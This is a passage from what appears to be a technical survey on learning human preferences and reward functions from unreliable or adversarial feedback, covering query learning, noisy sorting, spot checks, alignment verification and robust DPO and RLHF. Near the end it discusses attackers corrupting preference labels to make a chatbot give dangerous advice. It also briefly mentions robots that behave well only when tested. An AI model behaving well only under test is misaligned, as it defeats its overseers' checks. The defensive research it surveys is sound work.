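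If the person answers "I don't know" about up to five ingredients, the learner can finish with 20 questions and at most 32 proposals. But if the person can lie about five ingredients and denies every allergy, the learner gets 20 "no" answers and every set of five is still possible. Each question about a card and each proposal may then rule out only one set, so the learner may need at least 15,503 more questions and proposals. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of lies.

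The number of proposals needed for omissions also grows exponentially in this example, though more slowly. The example therefore left open whether some class is learnable in polynomial time with omissions but not with lies. (Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury (2004), in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, answered this question for a large group of classes, those closed under projection. A class is closed under projection if fixing the values of some attributes always leaves a rule of the same kind. Checklists have this property, because if every answer cites sources, "cites sources" drops off each list and leaves a shorter checklist. Bisht and colleagues prove that if such a class can be learned in polynomial time from correct answers, it can also be learned in polynomial time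 with either omissions or lies. Their algorithm can also handle some errors in the replies to equivalence queries.

They describe the 1997 questions as settled. For classes closed under projection, lies are indeed no harder to handle than omissions, if the standard is polynomial time. But the theorem doesn't cover other classes, and polynomial time is a loose standard. The 240 questions and the 71,000 questions in the checklist example both come from polynomial bounds, but few overseers would consider them similar.

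### Comparing a preference with its neighbors

The CP-net algorithm described earlier uses only comparisons, so it can't rely on counterexamples when answers are wrong. Alanazi and colleagues show that if an adversary can corrupt 2^(n−1−k) answers, no algorithm that relies on comparisons can be sure of recovering a CP-net with n attributes, each with up to k parents.

With ten attributes and at most one parent each, the limit is 2^8 = 256 answers. For example, the table row for preferring a warning when an answer recommends action applies to 256 pairs of answers, one for each setting of the other eight attributes. If the overseer gets all 256 wrong, the learner can't distinguish them from someone with the opposite preference. If the overseer says "I don't know" to all of them, the learner has no evidence about the row. These pairs make up 5% of the 5,120 possible questions, so an overseer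 can answer 95% of the questions correctly and still make one of their preferences impossible to recover.

Each additional parent halves the limit because each row then applies to half as many pairs. When an attribute can depend on all nine others, a row may apply to just one pair. A single bad answer is then enough to get that row wrong, since no other question tests it.

If the wrong answers are far enough apart, the learner can correct them by asking about neighboring pairs. For example, the test question about warnings in which the other nine attributes are all "no" has nine neighbors, each with one of those attributes switched to "yes". The preference about warnings has at most one parent, so at least eight of the neighbors must have the same true answer as the original. For this overseer, the true answer is "no warning" for eight neighbors and "warning" for the ninth, because the ninth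 switches "recommends action" to "yes".

The learner asks the overseer all nine questions and uses the majority answer in place of the reply to the original question. If two of the nine replies are wrong, the right answer still wins by at least 6 to 3.

Alanazi and colleagues prove that this works if, among the neighbors of every pair, there are at most n − 2 − 2k omissions or at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 lies. For ten attributes and one parent, that is six omissions or two lies. The limit on lies is slightly lower than necessary, because with three lies the right answer would still win by 5 to 4, although four can reverse the result. The guarantee weakens quickly as preferences become more complicated. It covers four omissions or one lie with up to two parents, and two omissions but no lies with up to three.

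To protect against lies, the learner has to check every answer, which turns about 50 questions into about 450. Omissions require fewer extra questions because the learner needs the neighbors only when the overseer says "I don't know", so five omissions would add at most 45.

Where the wrong answers fall matters far more than how many there are. An adversary who chooses their positions can make learning impossible with 256 wrong answers out of 5,120. With careful spacing, 640 could be wrong without any pair having more than two wrong neighbors.

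The vote also works well when errors are persistent but fall on pairs at random. If 5% of answers are wrong, all fifty votes will be right about 98% of the time, compared with about 8% without the neighbors. If 20% are wrong, that chance falls to about 10% even with the vote. The learner would then need more voters, such as the 36 pairs that differ from the original in two attributes, at least 28 of which have the same true answer as the original.

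Even when the vote works, it removes any unusual answer that the neighbors don't support, including one that reflects a real exception in the overseer's preferences. The theorem rules out such exceptions by assuming that the overseer's preferences have few parents.

### Persistent errors that fall at random

Random errors are easier to handle than adversarial ones because any large group of related answers will probably be mostly right. A few errors may barely affect an algorithm that averages many answers, but a single error can mislead one that relies on a single answer at each step.

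Angluin and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ron and Rubinfeld that uses related answers to learn finite automata. A finite automaton is a rule that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps track only of which of a finite number of states it is in. An overseer's rule for judging conversations might have one state for "the chatbot has given medical advice" and another for "it has not". If two conversations lead to the same state, the overseer should give them the same verdict whenever both continue in the same way. A learner can compare the verdicts over many continuations and still see that the conversations match when some verdicts are randomly wrong.

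Ron and Rubinfeld's method tolerates any fixed error rate below one half, even though repeating a question never helps. But it recovers the target only approximately, and it measures error as if every sequence of a given length were equally likely, which isn't true of real conversations.

It also helps if the overseer makes only one kind of mistake. Angluin and Slonim extend their method for handling random omissions to an overseer who sometimes rejects acceptable answers but never accepts unacceptable ones. Someone who says no whenever in doubt might come close to behaving this way, and the learner could then rely on every yes.

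A learner ranking n items can recover the correct order with high probability if it can repeat comparisons and take the majority answer to each, according to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*. *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) considers a learner that gets only one answer for each pair. Each answer has the same minimum chance of being right, which is above one half, and errors on different pairs are independent. For large n, this learner can't recover the exact order.

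The difficulty comes from items that are next to each other in the true order. Every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison can show which of the two is better. If that answer is wrong, the other answers can't reveal the error. Fifty items form 49 neighboring pairs, and with a 10% error rate, the chance that all 49 direct comparisons are right is 0.9^49, or about 0.6%.

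Braverman and Mossel's algorithm therefore looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that this order is close to the true one, and that finding it takes a number of comparisons proportional to n log n. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponent grows so fast with the error rate that the result is mainly theoretical. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (Braverman and Mossel, 2009) gives a faster version.

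*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) aims to quickly produce an order with small dislocation instead of searching for the best-fitting order. Small dislocation means that items end up close to their correct positions, which is often good enough for preferences. A developer can still use a list in which some neighbors have swapped places to pick one of the overseer's favorite answers, but can't rely on it to tell which of the top two is better.

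### Are people's errors spread out?

All of these guarantees that work without counterexamples require the wrong answers to be scattered, either by chance or because no neighborhood contains many of them. But existing evidence suggests that human errors cluster.

In Lang and Baum's digit experiment, the images most similar to an ambiguous blur were other blurs, so asking about them would have produced more unreliable answers. Angluin and colleagues add that, according to cognitive psychology studies, people are typically inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (2013) concludes from the digit experiment that people make more labeling errors when the cases are unnatural. It studies learners that can ask only about cases close to real examples.

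The CP-net algorithm also asks some unnatural questions. One test question is about an answer that has all the other attributes at once, so it recommends action, cites sources, stays short, uses technical terms, works through an example and so on. Each neighbor drops only one of these attributes, so it is almost as unnatural.

Misunderstandings cluster even more tightly. Suppose the overseer answers questions about warnings wrongly whenever some condition holds, and correctly otherwise. The table shows how many neighbors share the error when the learner asks about a pair that meets the condition.

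| When the overseer misjudges warnings | Pairs with a wrong answer | Wrong neighbors, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 512 | 9 |
| In technical answers | 256 | 8 |
| In answers that are both technical and formal | 128 | 7 |
| When four other attributes have particular values | 32 | 5 |
| When seven other attributes have particular values | 4 | 2 |

The theorem allows for up to two lies, so it covers only the last of these cases. Few people have a misunderstanding that depends on seven attributes at once. Someone who skims technical answers, or who thinks warnings are out of place in formal writing, will also be wrong about most of the neighbors, so the vote will give the same wrong answer.

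Neighboring questions are more useful against errors specific to one pair of answers. If the overseer misreads a sentence in one answer and then sticks to that first impression, a new pair of answers gives them another chance to judge correctly. Neighboring questions can then reduce the effect of these errors, as repeating a question does for independent errors.

Before relying on such votes, developers can check whether the overseer's errors are scattered or clustered among neighboring pairs. They could ask a specialist to review a sample of the overseer's answers and, for each wrong one, the answers to its nine neighbors. If the overseer gets 5% of pairs wrong overall and about the same share of those neighbors wrong, the errors are scattered and voting should work. If the overseer gets 50% of those neighbors wrong, the vote will often go the wrong way, however low the overall error rate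 is. A specialist who shares the overseer's misunderstanding will miss the errors it causes.

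## Can a person reliably approve or correct a complete model of their preferences?

A person can often point out a mistake in a model of their preferences, but probably can't confirm that no mistakes remain. An equivalence query relies on both abilities. The learners in the previous section could recover from wrong answers about single cases because correct counterexamples later exposed those errors. If approvals and counterexamples can also be wrong, most of those guarantees no longer hold.

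### What a complete proposal buys

Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 attributes of a chatbot's answers, and an overseer cares about only five of them. A learner that can only ask for comparisons needs at least 1,000 questions, because any attribute might matter. If the learner can also propose complete models, it can start by proposing that the overseer has no preferences, and each counterexample then reveals one. Alanazi and colleagues describe such an algorithm, by Koriche and Zanuttini, which needs at most six proposals and about 60 comparisons if the preferences form a tree CP-net with four dependencies among the five attributes. Koriche and Zanuttini also proved that no efficient algorithm can learn CP-nets from proposals (equivalence queries) alone.

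Alanazi and colleagues doubt that people can answer equivalence queries about their preferences, which ask them to approve a complete model or give a counterexample. In the only practical uses they know of, a program answers the queries, as when verification software checks a guess about what another program does. A tree CP-net on ten yes/no attributes has at most 19 table rows, so an overseer could read it in a minute. But each row about an attribute with a parent covers 256 pairs of answers, and to find an exception the overseer would have to think of a pair where the row fails.

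### Mistakes in use as counterexamples

One reply is that the learner can collect counterexamples from its own wrong predictions, as Angluin and Slonim suggest, without showing anyone the model. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) give the example of a search engine in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*. If a user skips the second, third and fourth results and clicks on the fifth, the engine can infer that the fifth should have ranked above those three.

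Alanazi and colleagues consider this reply and doubt that it helps with preferences. A shop needs to find the best product for a customer, while an equivalence query covers every pair of products, including pairs the customer would never consider. A chatbot that writes several answers and shows the one its reward model ranks highest does compare arbitrary pairs, but the user sees only the top answer, so they can't correct the comparison.

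Each counterexample is then a bad answer given to a real user, and the earlier checklist example, with 30 features and five wrong replies, could require 158 such answers. The user also has to notice the mistake. Someone who unknowingly runs insecure code will not report the problem, and the learner will count the silence as approval.

### Random spot checks

The usual substitute for an equivalence query is to draw cases at random, ask the teacher about each, and accept the model if it gets them all right. A failed check serves as the counterexample. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, give the number of checks for the i-th proposal as

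(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2),

rounded up. A model that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases passes m random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than exp(−εm). With the number of checks in the formula, this is at most δ/2^i. These chances add up to no more than δ however many models the learner proposes. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first proposal needs 369 checks, the second 439 and the tenth 993.

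The formula assumes that the overseer answers every check correctly. If the overseer is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect model has about a six in a billion chance of passing 369 checks. If the errors are independent, the learner can fix this with relatively few extra questions by asking again only when the overseer disagrees with the model. It would need 389 checks instead of 369, because the overseer will sometimes wrongly agree with a mistake. A perfect model would produce about 19 disagreements, and asking five more times about each would add roughly 100 questions. There is about a 2% chance that the majority of the five answers would wrongly confirm at least one disagreement.

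Asking again doesn't help if the errors are persistent. The learner will keep revising a correct model until it reproduces the overseer's mistakes.

Spot checks also tend to miss rare cases. If one request in 10,000 is about a dangerous drug interaction, the 369 checks have a 96% chance of including none. Reducing ε to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 checks for the first proposal. A developer can draw a separate set of checks from rare cases known to matter, but not from dangers that nobody has thought of. For example, 369 checks on drug interactions would limit the error within that group to 1%.

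The guarantee also applies only to the distribution the checks came from. Gourdeau shows that if an adversary can alter a single yes/no attribute of each case after training, no algorithm that learns from random examples can guarantee a low error rate for every distribution, except for trivial kinds of rule. Gourdeau also studies a stronger check, in which the teacher vouches for every case within some distance of a sampled one. For many kinds of rule, a guarantee for every distribution is possible only if this distance is at least as large as the changes the cases will undergo. With ten attributes and up to two changes, the teacher would have to vouch for 56 cases at each check.

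### False approvals and false counterexamples

A false approval ends the learning, so the model keeps its remaining mistakes. The checklist algorithm first proposes an empty list that rejects every answer. An overseer who approves this without reading it stops the learner before it has learned anything. Careless approvals seem likely, given how rarely people in the choice-blindness experiment noticed a swapped choice. A developer could estimate how often an overseer approves carelessly by planting known mistakes in some proposals and counting how many the overseer misses.

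A false counterexample keeps the learning going but gives the learner a false record. The overseer from the previous section has a single checklist, which requires an answer to cite sources and admit uncertainty. Suppose the learner proposes exactly this checklist, but the overseer misreads a long, formal answer that meets it and calls the answer unacceptable. The learner then deletes the correct checklist and records the answer as unacceptable.

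The learner then rebuilds the checklist from an answer that has all four features. It can't drop brevity, because that would leave the misread answer, which it has recorded as unacceptable. It therefore proposes "sources, uncertainty, short". The overseer may point out that a long, informal answer with sources and uncertainty is acceptable, and the learner then adds the correct checklist back. If the overseer approves this proposal, the mistake has done no lasting harm. But if the overseer rejects the long, formal answer again, the learner deletes the correct checklist again, and this cycle can repeat forever.

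### Learning when any correction may be wrong

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe give an algorithm that tolerates both false approvals and wrong corrections. It assumes that each reply to a proposed model is correct with probability p, which must be above one half. The remaining replies can be anything, including deliberately misleading ones.

The algorithm treats each possible model as a point in a network and links two models if a teacher who sees one could correct it to the other. Every correct reply must lie on a shortest path from the proposed model to the true one. For rankings, this holds if the teacher corrects a ranking by swapping two neighboring items. It also holds if the teacher moves one item ahead of a block of others, as in the search example, as long as longer moves count as longer links. If the teacher may swap any two items, no network meets this requirement.

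With three items, A, B and C, there are six rankings. Suppose the learner proposes ABC, and the teacher correctly replies that B should come before A. Three rankings remain: BAC, BCA and CBA. BCA is a better next proposal than BAC, even though BAC makes just the requested change, because BCA lies between the other two. If the teacher corrects BCA, only one ranking will fit the reply, so two proposals are always enough.

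In general, the learner proposes the model with the smallest total distance to all the remaining models. No correction can then point towards more than half of them. If one did, a step in that direction would bring the learner closer to more than half of the models and at most one step further from each of the others, so the total distance would fall below the minimum, which is impossible. Each correct reply therefore removes at least half of the remaining models. For ten items, the learner needs at most 21 proposals, compared with up to 45 if it only makes the swaps the teacher asks for.

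When replies can be wrong, the learner reweights models instead of discarding them, as in the noisy search for a length limit. The information bound is again the main term in the expected number of proposals. For ten items, it is about 78 when a fifth of the replies are wrong.

The smaller terms can matter a lot in practice. At the end, the algorithm shows the teacher each surviving candidate repeatedly and returns one that the teacher approves at least half the time. If five candidates survive and the algorithm is allowed to fail 5% of the time, it could show each one 35 times, and people would remember their earlier replies.

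Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe acknowledge that false approvals could be much more common than other errors, for example because a user didn't look far enough down a ranking to see the mistake. If a user approves a wrong ranking more than half the time, that ranking may well win the final vote.

The algorithm can also learn CP-nets if the teacher corrects the verdict on one pair of answers at a time. For the 2.4 trillion tree CP-nets on ten attributes, about 41 proposals would be enough if every reply were correct. If a fifth of the replies are wrong, the main term in the number of proposals is about 148, which matches the earlier information bound. But Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe note that the intermediate proposals may not belong to the class of models being learned. The overseer might then have to check 5,120 separate verdicts that no short table summarizes.

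A person can more easily point out a mistake in a limited batch of answers than approve or correct a complete model. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke (2011) study a learner that shows a person a set of cases and asks for one with a particular label. For example, an expert looks at about a hundred thumbnail images on a screen and points to a house, if there is one. A learner could show an overseer a hundred answers that its model accepts and ask for one that is unacceptable.

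Without noise, such questions can exponentially reduce the number of labels a learner needs. The savings are smaller when even the best available model disagrees with a share η of the labels. To get within ε of that model's error rate, the number of questions grows like dη²/ε², where d measures how complex the class of models is. Labeling random cases takes about dη/ε². With η = 0.03, these questions therefore need roughly 3% as many replies as random labeling, ignoring constants and logarithms.

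### When an adversary can choose the examples

Spot checks tolerate far fewer errors if an adversary can replace some of the cases as well as their labels. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that a learner can't guarantee an error rate below ε if the share of corrupted examples is

ε / (1 + ε)

or more. This holds however many examples the learner sees and however much computing power it has.

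For ε = 0.1, the limit is one example in eleven. Suppose an overseer accepts prose and one other format, either lists or tables, and 90% of the acceptable answers are prose. If the other format is lists, an adversary can replace one in eleven of the examples labeled "acceptable" with a table. The learner then sees prose answers, lists and tables in a ratio of 9:1:1. If the other format is tables, the adversary can insert lists and produce the same mixture. The adversary can hide the difference in the examples labeled "unacceptable" in the same way. The learner has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it rejects 10% of acceptable answers.

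For ε = 0.01, the limit is just under 1%. But if the cases are genuine and only their labels are randomly wrong, learners can tolerate any error rate below one half for many kinds of rule. Kearns and Li's limit is lower than the liar-game thresholds partly because in liar games the learner picks the questions, so the adversary can only falsify answers. Corrections that users send after deployment are closer to Kearns and Li's model, because users choose which cases to report.

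### Rules about sequences

The most direct tests of learning from unreliable teachers use finite automata, step-by-step rules that could describe how an overseer judges a conversation. Angluin's L* algorithm learns an automaton by asking whether it accepts particular sequences and whether a complete proposed automaton is correct. Ye and colleagues generated hundreds of random automata, corrupted their answers in several ways, and ran a variant of L* that replaced the questions about complete proposals with spot checks. They then measured whether the learned automaton was closer to the original than the corrupted answers were.

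When the answers were wrong at random, the algorithm removed some of the noise, and the learned automaton was usually closer to the correct answers than the noisy answers were. When the errors followed a pattern that depended on a running count, the algorithm learned the errors too. Ye and colleagues conclude that the algorithm works better the less structure the noise has. They also had to limit the number of proposals, because the corrupted answers may not match any finite automaton, in which case the learner could keep adding states forever.

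Another approach is to look for answers that contradict each other. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines questions about whether a sequence is acceptable with questions about which of two sequences is better. An acceptable sequence must never rank below an unacceptable one. If no automaton fits all the answers, the algorithm finds a set of conflicting answers, drops them and continues.

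Shah and colleagues tested this on a standard benchmark automaton with a simulated teacher. The learner needed more questions as the error rate rose, because each conflict made it discard earlier answers, some of which may have been correct. The method can't detect a wrong answer that contradicts nothing, such as one caused by a misunderstanding that the overseer applies consistently. It also still needs some way to check a complete proposal. In the main experiments, a program that knew the true automaton checked each proposal by picking a sequence on which it was wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that such checks are often impractical outside a simulation and that developers usually replace them with sampling.

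Related work by Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) uses preference questions to learn reward machines, automata that reward an AI agent based on the steps it has taken so far.

### Testing a finished system

A developer may only need to check whether a finished system acts on the right values, which can be easier than learning those values. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a driving test. They call a robot aligned to within ε if, starting from any situation, it achieves a result within ε of the best possible by the human's standards.

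The exact test relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the human's reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars, and that the robot uses the same features, perhaps with different weights. It also assumes that the robot always acts optimally under its own weights. Each of the human's preferences between two choices then limits which weights the robot can have and still agree with the human. The test consists of questions for the robot, leaving out any whose answer follows from the answers to the rest.

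In a small grid world where the human wants the robot to reach a goal quickly without entering water, two questions are enough to test whether the robot's preferences match. One asks whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to crossing more land, and the other asks whether it prefers crossing land to crossing water. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from the preferences of a simulated human. One test needed only six of the 100 original questions and classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

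A short test is sensitive to mistakes in its answer key. If each of six answers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the key has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a robot with the right values could then fail. Dropping redundant questions makes this worse, because a wrong answer can't follow from correct ones and so tends to stay in the test while many correct answers drop out. The version that Brown and colleagues used for driving also removes questions whose options score nearly the same under the human's estimated reward function. This should remove some of the wrong answers, especially those that contradict most of the others.

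Under still stronger assumptions, two questions can verify a robot's values across infinitely many environments. The tester must design two special environments and see everything the robot would do in each. The robot must again act optimally for some reward function, an assumption that excludes robots that behave well only during tests.

Brown and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment. A robot that chooses at random may happen to pick the right action every time it is observed. For example, a robot whose every action has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 actions.

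## How do reward-learning algorithms cope with inconsistent answers?

AI developers usually fit a numerical reward function, as in RLHF, and rarely look for an exact rule such as a checklist or a CP-net. There are infinitely many reward functions, but the learner still has two basic ways to use an answer. It can discard every reward function the answer contradicts, or keep them all and give the contradicted ones less weight.

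### What one wrong answer does

Suppose an overseer cares about an answer's accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 10. The reward is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity. The learner considers four values of w, including the true value, 0.8. It asks the overseer to choose between answer A, which is 4 points more accurate, and answer B, which is 4 points briefer. A's reward exceeds B's by 4w − 4(1 − w) = 8w − 4, which is 2.4 at the true weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this overseer picks A 92% of the time, but this time the overseer picks B by mistake.

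A learner that eliminates candidates permanently discards 0.6 and 0.8, since both favor A. If a later answer correctly rules out 0.2, only 0.4 will remain, and the learner will assign full certainty to the overseer caring more about brevity than accuracy. If the learner instead repeats the first question and gets the right answer, no candidate will remain, which at least shows that something went wrong.

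A reweighting learner updates the candidates as in the earlier search for a length limit, except that it now multiplies each candidate's weight by the Bradley–Terry probability of the overseer's answer under that candidate. In the table, each candidate starts with a weight of 25%.

| Value of w | Chance of picking B | Weight after the wrong answer | Weight after five right answers to the same kind of question |
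|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 46% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 34% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 16% | 46% |
| 0.8 (true) | 8% | 4% | 52% |

The slip costs the learner several questions, but the true value recovers.

Reweighting copes less well with a careless answer to an easy question. When two rewards differ by 10, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wrong choice a chance of about 1 in 22,000. A single misclick then counts as overwhelming evidence against the true reward function. The usual remedy is to assume that any answer may have been reversed with some small probability ε. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) sets out the resulting formula, in which the chance of a recorded answer is

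(1 − ε) × P(that choice) + ε × P(the opposite choice).

With ε = 5%, no answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Conservative DPO, a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a related formula. DPO is a popular method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. The conservative variant averages the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the opposite label, with weights of 1 − ε and ε. For any one pair, this average is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε, so training doesn't push that probability any higher.

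Both formulas use the same ε for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which the chance of a reversed label depends on the example. The Bradley–Terry model already assigns a higher chance of error to pairs that are close in quality, so the new loss should help most with errors that have little to do with closeness, such as those made when responses are too long for labelers to read properly.

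### Which comparisons reveal the weights?

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assume that utility is a weighted sum of m known attributes. They study both learners that only need to predict which of two outcomes the overseer prefers and learners that need to find the weights.

Prediction is easy if every answer is correct. The number of randomly drawn comparisons needed for a prediction error of ε grows like m/ε, where m is the number of attributes, so ten attributes and a 1% error require on the order of a thousand comparisons. If the overseer makes more mistakes when utilities are closer, as in the Bradley–Terry model, no efficient method works for every source of comparisons. A source might supply only pairs that the overseer finds almost equal, which would make the answers little better than random. Efficient prediction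 is possible if the pairs vary enough that near ties are rare.

An algorithm can fail to find the weights even when the overseer never makes a mistake. Suppose that in every pair, one answer is both more accurate and briefer than the other. The overseer will always pick that answer, whatever the value of w, so no number of such comparisons can show how the overseer trades accuracy against brevity. A dataset that mostly pairs good answers with plainly bad ones has nearly the same problem.

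Inconsistency can help the learner. If A is 2 points more accurate and 1 point briefer than B, the rewards differ by 1 + w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the overseer picks A 77% of the time if w is 0.2 and 86% of the time if w is 0.8, so the learner can estimate w from how often the overseer picks B. Ge and colleagues cite a proof that this works when the pairs vary in every direction, with an error that shrinks like √(m/n) after n comparisons. But this estimate depends entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes. An overseer who misclicks on 14% of questions would also pick A 86% of the time, and the learner would conclude that w is 0.8 whatever its true value.

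A learner that chooses its own pairs can learn the weights without relying on mistakes in the answers. It can ask whether the person prefers 4 points of accuracy or 4 points of brevity. If they choose accuracy, then w, the weight on accuracy, is above 0.5. The learner can then test whether w is above 0.75 by offering 2 points of accuracy or 6 points of brevity. Repeating this process is a binary search, and with m attributes the learner runs m − 1 of them. For ten attributes, it needs roughly 50 comparisons to get within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights if the answers are correct.

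For noisy answers, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and take the majority. If the vote is nearly even, the true weights must be close to the value the question tests, and that search can stop. The method is provably efficient, meaning that the number of answers grows polynomially, but that number is still very large. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model a respondent gives the right answer to even the clearest question only 73% of the time. For ten attributes and the same target of 0.05, their formula requires about 1.6 million repeats of each question to be 95% sure of success.

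Most of this comes from voting, which throws away information, as in noisy binary search. Ignoring logarithms, the number of answers needed grows like m²/ε² with repeat-and-vote, where ε is now the distance from the true weights. It grows only like m/ε² when a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to all the answers at once, provided the pairs are varied and the model is right. Choosing questions therefore helps most when the overseer is consistent or when the existing pairs contain few real trade-offs.

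### Choosing questions that people can answer

A learner designed to rule out as many reward functions as possible will often ask about near ties. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second seems equally likely to be best, asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference between those two speeds.

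A popular method called volume removal makes this mistake in an extreme form. It picks the question whose answer should, on average, remove the most weight from the candidates before rescaling. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score. Under every candidate, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen, so either answer removes half of every candidate's weight, and rescaling then restores the learner's previous weights. The method has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at another question before reaching one with identical options.

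Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the greatest expected information gain. This equals

the learner's uncertainty about the answer − the person's average uncertainty about the answer,

with both measured in bits. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the person's reward function. The best questions are therefore ones where the learner can't predict the answer but the person finds the choice easy.

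In the example with four values of w, all of these questions get the same score of 0.5 from volume removal:

| Choice | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical answers | 0 bits |
| 4 points more accurate or 4 points briefer | 0.35 bits |
| 10 points more accurate or 10 points briefer | 0.72 bits |

Making the trade-off starker doubles the information because the overseer makes fewer mistakes. This partly solves the problem of borderline cases discussed earlier, since a learner can test the same boundary with an easier question. But the starkest pair in this example compares a perfectly accurate answer of maximum length with a perfectly brief one that is completely wrong. People may weigh accuracy and brevity differently in such odd cases than they do in ordinary answers.

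Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated robot tasks, each with 100 randomly chosen reward functions and simulated people whose mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry model. Information gain learned faster than the other method in all four tasks and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. It led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Letting the simulated people answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further.

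They then ran a study with 15 people on two of the simulations and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier. In the simulations, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions. The samples are small, but the study is better evidence than the tests with simulated people that the method works when people don't follow the choice model that the learner assumes, because the simulated people followed it exactly.

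The learner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop. If each question has a drawback, such as taking up the person's time, the learner should stop once no question is informative enough to outweigh it. Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can't change this decision, because later questions never become more informative on average.

### Elimination with a vote

A learner that works by elimination can tolerate wrong answers if it discards a candidate only when more than one answer contradicts it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to reward functions represented by neural networks, which are too complex for the methods based on known attributes.

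The learner keeps 16 sample networks that fit the answers so far and asks about pairs on which the networks disagree. It collects the answers in batches of ten. Plain elimination keeps only the reward functions that agree with all ten answers, so a single false answer permanently removes the true one. The robust version assumes that at most a share γ of each batch is false. With γ = 20%, a reward function survives if it agrees with at least eight answers, and the true one always does if the assumption holds.

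Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the number of questions the learner needs when every answer is true. When some answers are false, they prove only that the learner keeps the true reward function, without saying how many more questions it needs to eliminate the others. That number presumably rises with γ, because a higher γ lets more wrong candidates through each batch.

Experiments tested the method on simulated movement tasks. A program answered the questions using the true reward, but reversed some of its answers at random. The baseline was the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an established method that fits a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives average scores over five runs, as a percentage of the score a robot achieves with the true reward.

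| Task and method | No false answers | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, baseline | 96% | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| Balancing a pole, batch cutting | 93% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| Walking, baseline | 94% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| Walking, batch cutting | 97% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Humanoid standing up, baseline | 51% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| Humanoid standing up, batch cutting | 64% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

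Batch cutting also did better than the baseline when 20% of answers were false, on two tasks with a robot hand and one with a four-legged robot. The baseline's steep decline fits the weakness of reweighting described above, because reversing answers at random produces many mistakes on easy pairs. These tests don't show whether adding a flip rate to the baseline would have worked as well as batch cutting.

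The tests also favored the method, because Xie and colleagues set γ equal to the true error rate and reversed a selection of the answers within each batch. The assumption about the share of false answers should therefore have held almost exactly. People's mistakes are less evenly spread. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches contain more than two errors, and the true reward function has only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. Raising γ to 40% would increase that chance to 72%. Losing the exact reward function may matter little if a similar one survives. In a test on the walking task with 20% of answers false, setting γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero caused a large drop in performance.

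### Guarantees when someone corrupts the labels

A flip rate describes careless mistakes, but someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a product or give dangerous advice will choose which labels to reverse. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), existing defenses either assume a particular pattern of noise, which may be unrealistic, or guard against the worst case, which tends to make them too cautious and hard to compute.

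Some defenses assume a limit on the share of corrupted comparisons but nothing about which ones are corrupted. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) considers a fixed dataset in which an adversary has altered a share ε of the comparisons. The learner estimates a range of plausible reward functions and trains the system to do well even under the least favorable of them. The guarantees depend on how well the data covers the behavior the system might adopt, because no defense can make up for missing comparisons.

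A learner that can keep asking questions should instead raise its reward estimates. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, presents an algorithm that raises them according to how many answers the attacker can change. The algorithm then keeps trying options that false answers have made look bad, and collects more comparisons about them. Its guarantee holds for any attacker who changes no more answers than assumed, and it behaves like the standard algorithm if there is no attack.

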